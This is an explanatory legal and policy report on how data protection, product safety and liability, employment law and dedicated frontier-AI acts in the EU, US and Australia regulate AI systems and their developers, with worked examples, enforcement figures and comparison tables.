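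Because developers train nearly all general-purpose models partly on personal data, data protection authorities can halt a whole AI service, as Italy's Garante did with ChatGPT in 2023 and later with DeepSeek. This power reaches further than the duties themselves, but an authority can use it only over a data problem, and the company can get the ban lifted by fixing that problem. OpenAI could have carried out all nine of the Garante's measures without testing whether ChatGPT gave dangerous instructions.

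Ireland's current inquiry into X is close to the limit of what the GDPR covers. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission began to investigate reports that users could get Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The inquiry covers X's legal basis for processing personal data and whether it carried out the required impact assessment. The GDPR covers these images because they show identifiable people. It would generally not apply to an image of an invented person, and the authorities would have to rely on criminal law or on rules for online platforms.

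## When does product law treat AI as a dangerous product?

Product law covers accidents that data protection law does little about, such as a forklift hitting a warehouse worker because its automatic brake failed to detect them. One part, safety law, sets conditions that a product must meet before a company may sell it, and officials can take the product off the market if it doesn't meet them. The other part, liability law, makes the producer pay compensation after a product has hurt someone. A company that followed every safety rule may still have to pay, unless it can prove that obeying a legal requirement caused the defect.

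### Machines that change their own behaviour

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It covers products from bench saws to warehouse robots. Manufacturers must assess the risks and meet a long list of health and safety requirements. For most machines, they check their own compliance.

Six categories of machinery product need an outside assessment, according to a summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts, and two involve AI. The first AI category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that rely on machine learning, such as a camera system that stops a robot arm when someone comes near. The second is machines with such a system built in, although the outside assessment then covers only that system.

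The manufacturer has to hire a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for this work. The body can examine a sample and its design, approve and monitor the manufacturer's whole quality system, or inspect each machine.

The regulation also limits what a self-evolving machine may do after its sale:

- It must not act beyond its defined task and the space in which it may move.
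- Its learning must not change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard.
- It must record data on the safety decisions its software makes, and the manufacturer must be able to produce each record for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) thinks the term covers most components based on machine learning, including models that stopped learning before they were sold, because training makes them hard to predict. A narrower reading would cover only systems that continue to learn in use. The wording gives this reading some support, since manufacturers must assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour, and a model that has stopped learning doesn't evolve.

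The difference affects many products. Suppose a forklift has a camera system that a company trained once and then froze. On the broad reading, a notified body must assess the system. On the narrow reading, the system is probably an ordinary device for detecting people, and a manufacturer that follows official standards covering all the requirements can assess it without one.

The EU AI Act would have added its own duties for AI in machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved those duties out of the AI Act to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments. Under the Council of the EU's published text (2026), the European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028. The EU also postponed the AI Act's duties for AI in other products to that date.

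In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this move leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They describe a forklift whose AI brake fails, with no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The move itself causes little delay for workers, because the AI Act's duties would not have applied to machinery before August 2028 either, and the machinery regulation's rules start in January 2027. The larger risk is that the Commission writes weaker requirements than the ones it has to match. EUROGIP also thinks the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

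The forklift example shows a gap. The regulation requires a record of the brake's decisions if the system is self-evolving, but only so that the manufacturer can show an authority that the machine complies. It gives the driver and the workplace safety representative no right to see the record.

### Approving a medical device's future versions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and manufacturers must normally get another review for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant better than software that its maker retrains every few months. Congress addressed the problem in the December 2022 omnibus spending law, which added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

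Section 515C lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device, so that the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another application. The device must be safe and effective without the changes, and the FDA can require performance standards, updated labels and a notice if the device doesn't work as planned. The section applies to all devices, but it is most useful for AI. The FDA's guidance recommends that a plan for AI software describe the changes, the method for testing them and their likely benefits and risks.

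Suppose a company sells software that flags bleeding in brain scans. The company's plan allows it to retrain the model on images from new hospitals, as long as each new version does at least as well as the original on 2,000 test scans, 400 of which show bleeding.

| Version | Bleeds found, of 400 | Healthy scans cleared, of 1,600 | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 372 (93%) | 1,440 (90%) | Sell it, after FDA review |
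| First retraining | 380 (95%) | 1,472 (92%) | Release it without a new review |
| Second retraining | 388 (97%) | 1,408 (88%) | Not release it under the plan |
| Version that also detects skull fractures | Any result | Any result | Apply for a new review |

The second retrained version finds 16 more bleeds than the original but raises 32 more false alarms. Some doctors might prefer it, but the company agreed to the limit in advance and would have to go back to the FDA.

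The company runs these tests itself, and the FDA doesn't check each result before release. If the company tried 20 versions on the same 2,000 scans, one could pass by luck, so a good plan would require fresh scans. Section 515C applies only to medical devices. A general chatbot is usually not a device if its developer doesn't intend it for medical use, even though many people ask chatbots about their symptoms.

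### Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act

The UK has passed a crime and policing law that includes a power to extend online safety duties to more chatbots, but the new duties don't appear to be in force yet.

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and to protect children from some legal but harmful content. It covers search services, pornography sites and services where users share content with one another. It can cover a chatbot, for instance one that searches the web or lets users publish characters for others to talk to, but it may not cover one that only answers a single user from its own training. In January 2026 the regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X over sexualised images that people had made with Grok, but said the act didn't let it investigate the making of such images in the separate Grok app.

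The next month the government promised to apply the illegal content duties to all chatbots by amending the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already in Parliament and also covered shoplifting, knives and antisocial behaviour. The bill became law in spring 2026. The amendment appears to let ministers change the Online Safety Act by regulation to deal with illegal AI-generated content. This let the government legislate before it had worked out the details, but Parliament can't amend regulations line by line as it can a bill.

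The bill also made it an offence to make or supply AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. The government added a way for approved organisations to legally test whether models can produce such images.

### Software as a product

In the EU, a person injured by a product has to show that it was defective and caused the harm, but not that the producer was careless. Lawyers disagreed about whether the original 1985 rules covered software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles this by counting software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

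A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, including some misuse, and a long list of warnings doesn't make an unsafe product safe.

The EU's Product Liability Directive excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer could argue that the advice was only information. The injured user could reply that the software generated the advice while running, and that the directive covers harm that software causes in operation. No court seems to have decided this yet, and the answer will determine whether the directive covers the most common use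 of chatbots.

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. Under the new EU directive, it can't do so if the cause is software, an update or a missing security update within its control, and its control lasts as long as it can supply updates. The preamble adds that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. If continued learning changes a product substantially, it counts as a new product and the ten-year limit on claims restarts.

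A producer can still avoid liability if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect at any point while the producer controlled the product. If researchers publish a flaw a year after launch, while the developer can still fix it, the developer can't avoid liability by showing that nobody knew about the flaw at launch. Member states can remove this defence for some kinds of product.

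**Free and open-source software.** The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts code online isn't liable under it, but a company that builds the code into its product is liable for defects in it. Supplying software in exchange for personal data counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

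AI models with published weights are harder to classify. Many licences restrict how people may use the model, so the model may not count as free software under the directive. A company may also give away a model to attract customers to its paid services, which a court could regard as commercial.

### How an injured person proves the defect

A person who sues over an AI product rarely has access to its logs or test results. Under the directive, once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the producer to disclose relevant evidence and, if necessary, to present it in a form people can understand. The court must limit the order to what is proportionate and can keep trade secrets confidential.

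The directive also lets courts presume some facts. The table shows what the claimant has to establish and what the court then presumes.

| The claimant shows that | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| The producer failed to disclose evidence as ordered | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | A defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | A defect |
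| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption matters most for AI. The preamble gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of what a claimant might otherwise have to explain, and claimants only have to argue that the difficulty exists, not prove it. The producer can rebut every presumption with its own evidence.

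Under the preamble, a product that lacks legally required logging equipment counts as breaking a mandatory safety rule. If the forklift in Ståhl and Romani's example was required to record its braking decisions but could not, an injured worker could use the missing record to establish a presumption of defect.

### National laws and the withdrawn AI directive

The directive covers products first sold or put into use after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, which would have left products sold on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones, so the EU corrected the date in May 2026. A robot first sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if it hurts someone in 2030. A chatbot launched in 2024 could come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially.

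A directive takes effect through national laws, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. In early December it was still unclear how many would be ready. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace its 1989 product liability act. If a state is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows, and the person may be able to sue the state for losses the delay caused.

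The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in September 2022. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. It could have helped job applicants whom an AI system had rejected on discriminatory grounds, for example, whereas the product liability rules don't cover discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Fault-based claims remain under national law, which differs between member states.

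### A hard case: a general-purpose model in someone else's product

Suppose a Dutch company sells a home hub that controls kitchen appliances by voice. The hub sends each request over the internet to a general-purpose model from a US developer. A customer asks the hub to keep the soup warm. The model turns the hob to full heat and leaves it on, starting a fire that burns the customer and damages the kitchen.

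The hub company is liable for the hub. It chose to integrate the model, so it is also liable for damage that a defect in the model causes, even if it could not have inspected the model. The customer can sue a company in the EU without having to deal with the US developer.

The developer is also liable if the model was defective and made the hub defective. Its best defence is that the fault lay in the hub's design, for example because the hub company let the model set any temperature without confirmation and never told it which commands were dangerous. The defence would be weaker if the developer had advertised the model for controlling appliances, or if the same model had made similar mistakes in other companies' products. The customer can ask the court to order both companies to disclose their logs, which may show whether the model misunderstood the request or the hub sent it a garbled one.

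If both companies are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from either. If the hub company had instead downloaded a free model from a non-commercial project, it alone would be liable. If it had substantially changed the developer's model by retraining it without the developer's consent, it would count as the manufacturer of the changed model.

The directive covers only some kinds of loss. The amounts below are invented.

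| Customer's loss | Amount | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and lost wages after the burns | €12,000 | Yes |
| Damage to the kitchen | €18,000 | Yes |
| Recovery of family photos stored on the hub | €600 | Yes |
| The hub itself | €400 | No, because it is the defective product |
| Groceries the hub ordered by mistake the same day | €900 | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The customer can recover €30,600 of the €31,900. Compensation for pain depends on national law, and the directive also covers psychological harm if a doctor recognises it as a medical condition. If the hub had leaked the customer's health records, they would need to use data protection law instead. If this had happened in a restaurant, an injured cook could claim for burns, but the restaurant could not claim under the directive for its kitchen. The directive doesn't compensate companies or cover property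 used only for work.

Neither company can use a contract to reduce what it owes the customer, but their contract can affect how they split the bill. The directive lets the maker of a finished product agree not to seek repayment from a small software company that supplied part of it. It has no such provision for large developers, so national contract law determines whether their terms of service can limit their liability to business customers. If such a limit is valid, the hub company could pay most of the €30,600 even if the model caused the fire.

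## What does employment law require of AI at work?

Under employment law, an employer that uses AI to help decide whom to hire, how much to pay or whom to dismiss remains responsible for those decisions. Legislators have added AI to employment law in at least four ways. Illinois extended an existing ban on discrimination to cover AI, and New York City requires employers to publish statistics on their hiring tools. The EU restricts how delivery and ride-hailing platforms use algorithms to manage people. The Australian state of New South Wales brought AI under its workplace safety law.

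| Law | Who must comply | Who can act on a breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Nearly all employers in the state | The worker, through the state's human rights department or in court | Compensation such as back pay; no separate fine for AI |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use certain hiring or promotion tools | The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which takes complaints | Up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one |
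| EU Platform Work Directive | Platforms that organise paid work through an app or website | Workers, their representatives and national authorities | For breaches of the data rules, up to €20 million or 4% of turnover; national law sets the rest |
| New South Wales safety act, as amended | Businesses that use algorithms, AI, automation or online platforms at work | The state regulator, SafeWork NSW; union officials can inspect | Up to A$66,770 for a company that refuses an inspection; larger fines for unsafe work |

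### Illinois: a ban on discriminatory effects

Illinois bans employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, promotion, discipline, dismissal and similar matters, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*. A worker doesn't have to show that the employer meant to discriminate. The act also forbids using zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. The rule covers businesses with as few as one employee for 20 weeks of the year.

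Suppose a supermarket chain ranks applicants with a model that favours those likely to stay for years. If people with long commutes tend to leave sooner, the model may give lower ranks to applicants from distant, mostly Black neighbourhoods. The chain could be breaking the law even if nobody there thought about race.

A rejected applicant would struggle to find this out. The amendment doesn't require the chain to test its model or publish any results, and an applicant can't see a pattern from one rejection. The act does require the employer to notify "an employee" that it uses AI, but it defines employees as people who perform paid work in the state, apprentices and applicants for apprenticeships, which leaves out ordinary job applicants. A court would probably still apply the ban on discrimination to them, since the act names recruitment and hiring. It is less clear whether they must receive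 notice, and the legislature left the details of notice to the human rights department's rules.

A worker who does find evidence can file a charge with the state or sue, according to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*.

### New York City: publish the statistics

New York City's rule has nearly the opposite design, because it sets conditions on using a tool rather than banning a result. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bans the use of an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit and notified candidates.

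Under Local Law 144, the auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines this as the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 80 of 200 men (40%) and 56 of 200 women (28%), the ratio for women is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.70. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The law sets no minimum, so the employer can publish 0.70 and keep using the tool. A woman rejected by the tool could cite the figure in a discrimination case.

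The city's rules also let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. The table continues the example with invented figures for the vendor's other customers.

| Data used | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| This employer | 80 of 200 (40%) | 56 of 200 (28%) | 0.70 |
| The vendor's other customers | 720 of 1,800 (40%) | 702 of 1,800 (39%) | 0.98 |
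| All customers together | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 758 of 2,000 (37.9%) | 0.95 |

The employer may publish an audit with the ratio of 0.95, and an applicant reading it would not learn that women do much worse at this company.

A high ratio also doesn't show that a tool chooses staff well, because picking applicants at random would give a ratio close to 1. The required tests leave out age and disability. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave auditors to decide how they get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino list the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered among the law's problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025). They work for a company that sells auditing, so they have an interest in more demanding audits,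 but readers can check both points against the rules.

### Few audits, and fewer inspections

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested the law from an applicant's side. They had 155 student investigators check whether each of 391 employers had posted an audit and a notice about its hiring tools. The students found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites another count, which found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

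These figures can't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's narrow interpretation, the employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule a human's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters consider a score alongside interviews can decide that its tool is exempt without telling anyone. An employer with no audit on its website may therefore be breaking the law, using an exempt tool or using no tool at all, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

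Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most of the tools may have been fair by this measure, but the published audits are a poor guide to hiring tools in general, because employers choose whether to treat the law as applying to them. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.70 has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, or to stop using the tool.

An active inspector could have questioned those decisions. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The auditors faced the same uncertainty about which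 tools the law covers, so some of the 17 may not be breaches, but the size of the gap still suggests that the department was missing breaches it could have found.

The department relied mainly on complaints but received only two in the two years. The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and three-quarters never reached the department. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers disclosed nothing.

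So an employer could decide for itself that the law did not apply and post nothing. Applicants then had no sign that a machine had screened them and no reason to complain, and the department rarely investigated without a complaint. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a full year could bring fines of $546,500, made up of $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 364. But the department was so unlikely to impose a fine that employers had little reason to fear one.

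The state Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which advises employers to prepare for a stricter approach. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city department agreed to most of the audit's 13 recommendations. No fine under the law appears to have become public since the audit.

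### The EU's rules for platforms

The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive leaves companies less room to decide whether it applies to them. It covers any company that organises paid work at a customer's request through an app or website and uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. A system counts even if it only supports a human decision. The directive excludes services whose main purpose is sharing assets, such as renting out homes.

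Its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees, starting from recruitment. Platforms may not use automated systems to:

- process data on a person's emotional or psychological state
- process private conversations, including those with other workers or a union
- collect data while the person is not working or offering to work
- predict whether someone will join a union or take part in collective action
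- infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, health or migration status
- identify a person by comparing biometric data, such as a face scan, with a database.

These are outright bans, whereas the GDPR usually lets a company justify its use of data. The directive also requires a data protection impact assessment whenever a platform uses automated monitoring or decision-making. The platform must ask workers for their views and give the assessment to their representatives.

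The directive requires platforms to explain the main factors their systems consider, how much weight each has, and the grounds on which they may close an account. Mondaq's *The gig is up* explains that only a person can suspend or dismiss a worker. The staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. If a flooded road makes a courier late for a week and the software recommends closing the account, an employee must make the decision, the platform must give its reasons in writing, and the courier can demand a review and a reply within two weeks. The employee could still approve whatever the software recommends, and the directive can't entirely prevent that.

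The directive also requires national courts to presume that someone is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Employee status can bring a minimum wage and sick pay. But each country applies its own test of direction and control, so the same courier could qualify in one country and not in another.

### Late laws, large fines and Spain's head start

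Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) write in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Both work for Human Rights Watch, which wants the directive in force quickly.

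A country that is late in writing the platform work directive into national law can face a fine from the EU Court of Justice. Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in protecting whistleblowers. Until a country passes the necessary law, its couriers generally can't enforce the new rules against a private platform, as with the product liability directive. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that Germany's upper house had urged the government to present a bill before the deadline and had suggested making platforms employ their workers directly. Many German couriers work for subcontractors. The directive entitles them to the same protection as people who contract directly with the platform, but national law has to set out how, for example by making both the platform and the subcontractor liable.

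Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions also fear some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protections. The directive forbids this, but someone would have to bring a case to prove that a government had broken the rule.

Enforcement so far rests on older laws. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The deadline for implementing the directive hadn't yet passed, so the fine presumably relied on the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's software unlawfully discriminated against couriers by cutting their access to shifts after they missed work, even because of illness or a strike.

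Spain acted before the EU with its 2021 "rider law", which presumes that delivery couriers are employees if a platform manages them through an algorithm. The law also changed the general statute on workers' rights, so that any company with a works council, the elected body that represents its staff, must tell the council which parameters and rules govern the algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. This applies to a bank that rates its staff with AI as well as to a delivery app. But the rule doesn't require companies to inform each worker or to have a human take any decision.

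The presumption had a slow effect on Glovo, one of Spain's largest delivery apps. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2020 that a Glovo courier was an employee, but Glovo kept using self-employed couriers for more than three years after the rider law took effect. It announced only in December 2024 that it would hire them. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company in unpaid contributions and fines.

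That sum shows how much more pressure inspectors can apply than New York's department did. But it concerns employment status, so it is weak evidence of whether works councils have learned anything useful from the disclosure rule. Other countries may also find it hard to get a similar result, because unpaid social security contributions are a large part of the claim against Glovo, and the directive's presumption doesn't apply to social security proceedings unless a member state extends it to them.

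### New South Wales: AI as a workplace hazard

The New South Wales parliament amended its Work Health and Safety Act in February 2026. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of such a system doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk.

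Where the system allocates work, the business also has to consider four risks, which the NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) lists as excessive workloads, excessive performance targets, excessive surveillance and unlawful discrimination. For example, a warehouse whose software raises the packing target each time workers meet it would have to consider whether the pace is causing injuries. The warehouse could not blame the software, because the duty belongs to the business. Holding Redlich's *NSW Digital Work Systems Act 2026* (2026) describes the law as covering any software that allocates work, but legislators deleted the word "software" from the definition to avoid including email. The remaining terms are broad enough to cover most rostering programs.

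Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws* reports that many commentators thought the general safety duty already covered AI. The main change is that union officials with an entry permit who suspect a breach can require a business to help them access and inspect the relevant system, after giving at least 48 hours' notice. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* points out that they could already inspect systems at a workplace. However, an algorithm running on a remote server is hard to inspect without the company's help.

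Business groups object that officials could see payroll files and workers' personal information. Their access is limited to systems relevant to a suspected breach, and a business can refuse if giving access would break another law. These limits partly address the objection, but a rostering system may be hard to separate from the personnel records it uses.

This design avoids one weakness of Local Law 144 because someone other than the employer can inspect the system. But the main duties and the inspection power can't start until at least a month after SafeWork NSW publishes guidelines, which first need three rounds of consultation. They still had no start date in late May, according to Holding Redlich's *Managing the use of Digital Work Systems in government agencies* (2026), and none appears to have been announced since. The opposition has promised to repeal the changes if it wins the next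 state election, due in March 2027, so they could be repealed before anyone has used them.

### What the laws ask of the company that builds the model

None of the four laws places a direct duty on a company for training the model. The Illinois rule on AI applies to "an employer", although other clauses in the same section also name employment agencies and agents. Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies. A vendor may commission an audit for its customers to use, but is not required to. The EU directive binds the platform even if another company wrote its software, and the New South Wales law binds the business that uses the system.

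Employment law can still affect developers through contracts. A platform can't explain how much weight its system gives each factor unless its supplier provides that information, so it has reason to demand it before buying. Holding Redlich expects businesses in New South Wales to put similar pressure on their suppliers. A large customer may be able to insist, but a small company that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank 60 CVs has little bargaining power, and the chatbot's developer may not know about the ranking.

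The developer could test for some of this bias without waiting for an employer's data by submitting the same CV many times, changing only the name to suggest a different sex or ethnic group, and comparing the scores. None of these laws requires that test. The EU AI Act comes closer because it will place duties directly on providers of AI systems meant for hiring, but the EU has postponed those duties until December 2027.

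General discrimination law may apply to some vendors sooner. Derek Mobley, who had been rejected for more than 100 jobs, sued Workday, whose software many of the employers used to screen applicants. Workday argued that it was not the employer. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting applicants to its software. The theory depends on that delegation, so it would be much harder to apply to a company that only supplied the underlying language model.

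## Do these rules reach the developers of frontier models?

Most of the rules in defence, budget, product and employment law apply to organisations that use AI or build it into something else. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, come under such rules mainly when they sign a Pentagon contract or handle personal data. Three dedicated AI acts, in California, New York and the European Union, place duties on these developers directly.

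### What oversight of a developer requires

To oversee a frontier developer, a government needs at least these things:

- knowledge of which companies are training the most capable models
- published safety plans, so that outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its promises
- tests by outsiders before release, because a developer in a hurry to launch may overlook problems
- quick reports of serious incidents
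- protection for employees who disclose dangers, since they often learn of a problem before anyone else
- security for model weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards
- the power to fine a developer or halt a model.

### What the dedicated acts provide

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The state can fine the developer for breaking its own plan, but the act sets no minimum for what the plan must achieve, so a company can make compliance easier by promising less. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments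 for models it uses internally, normally every three months.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the changes aligned the act with California's. But the act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Large developers must register with the office, disclose their main owners and pay its costs. Those that fail to register face a penalty of $1,000 a day plus the unpaid costs.

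The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives loss of control and cyberattacks as examples of such risks. The chapter's duties began in August 2025, though models already on sale then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out how a developer can meet them. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code and Meta has not, but the act binds Meta too.

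| Function | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing who is training what | No register | Register of large developers, with a public list | Developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold |
| Published safety plans | Yes | Yes, in more detail | Developer must document its model; the code adds a safety plan, which goes to the AI Office |
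| Outside testing before release | Developer must explain how it uses outside assessors | Same | Developer must test; the code normally requires outside testers as well |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Without undue delay |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who work on serious risks | None | Under the EU's general whistleblower law |
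| Security of model weights | Developer must set out its practices and follow them | Same | Developer must provide adequate security |
| Power to fine or halt | Up to $1 million per violation; no power to halt | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation; no power to halt | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; can order a model off the market |

None of these acts requires a developer to get outside approval before releasing a model. In California and New York, a developer could presumably state in its plan that it uses no outside assessors and still comply.

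The American definitions of an incident are also narrow. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a model and the theft hurt nobody, the developer would probably not have to inform California. SB 53's whistleblower chapter also counts damage to property, so the same theft could be a critical safety incident in one part of the act but not in another.

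### What the other laws supply

The table below applies the same list to the rules that legislators put into other kinds of law.

| Function | Defence acts | Budget and spending bills | Data protection law | Product law | Employment law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing who is training what | Only through American investors in foreign developers | No | No | No | No |
| Published safety plans | No | No | No; impact assessments can stay private | No | No |
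| Outside testing before release | Pentagon will assess major systems it already uses | Money for voluntary tests by CAISI, the federal testing centre | No | For some machines and medical devices | Bias audits of hiring tools |
| Incident reports | Not yet | No | For breaches of personal data | For medical devices, among others | For serious workplace accidents |
| Whistleblower protection | At Pentagon contractors | No | In the EU | In the EU | For reporting suspected breaches of law |
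| Security of model weights | Planned for Pentagon contractors | No | Only if the weights contain personal data | No | No |
| Power to fine or halt | Through contracts | Fines for operators of AI companions | Yes, over personal data | Yes, over unsafe products | Against employers and platforms |

These laws do least on the first two functions. Only the COINS Act uses training computation as a criterion, and it applies to investors, not developers. None of the laws requires a developer to publish a safety plan.

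Frontier models do not have to undergo outside testing before release, when it would help most. CAISI can test a model at that stage only if the developer agrees, and the notified bodies that check some machines before sale have no role in checking general-purpose chatbots.

Employment law does better at protecting whistleblowers. California's labour code has long protected employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. An engineer who thought a legal model was dangerous would have had less protection, because there was no breach to report. SB 53 partly closed this gap by adding a chapter to the labour code that protects employees who disclose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken a law.

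The new chapter covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who found an alarming test result would have to rely on the older rule. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. New York's act has no such chapter.

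The defence act for fiscal year 2013 expanded protection for employees of Pentagon contractors who tell members of Congress or an inspector general, among others, about a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it may protect staff at the frontier developers that have Pentagon contracts.

The strongest sanctions are in data protection law. Italy's data protection authority used it to halt ChatGPT, whereas neither California's nor New York's AI act would allow an official to halt a service.

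### Users, and models that nobody has bought

The gaps in the second table have two recurring causes. The first is that many of these laws put the duty on whoever uses the AI, as with New York City's audit rule and the Pentagon's assessments. This often makes sense, because a supermarket that is hiring, for example, knows which job it is filling and who applied. But a user can't retrain the model, secure its weights or see what the developer found in testing.

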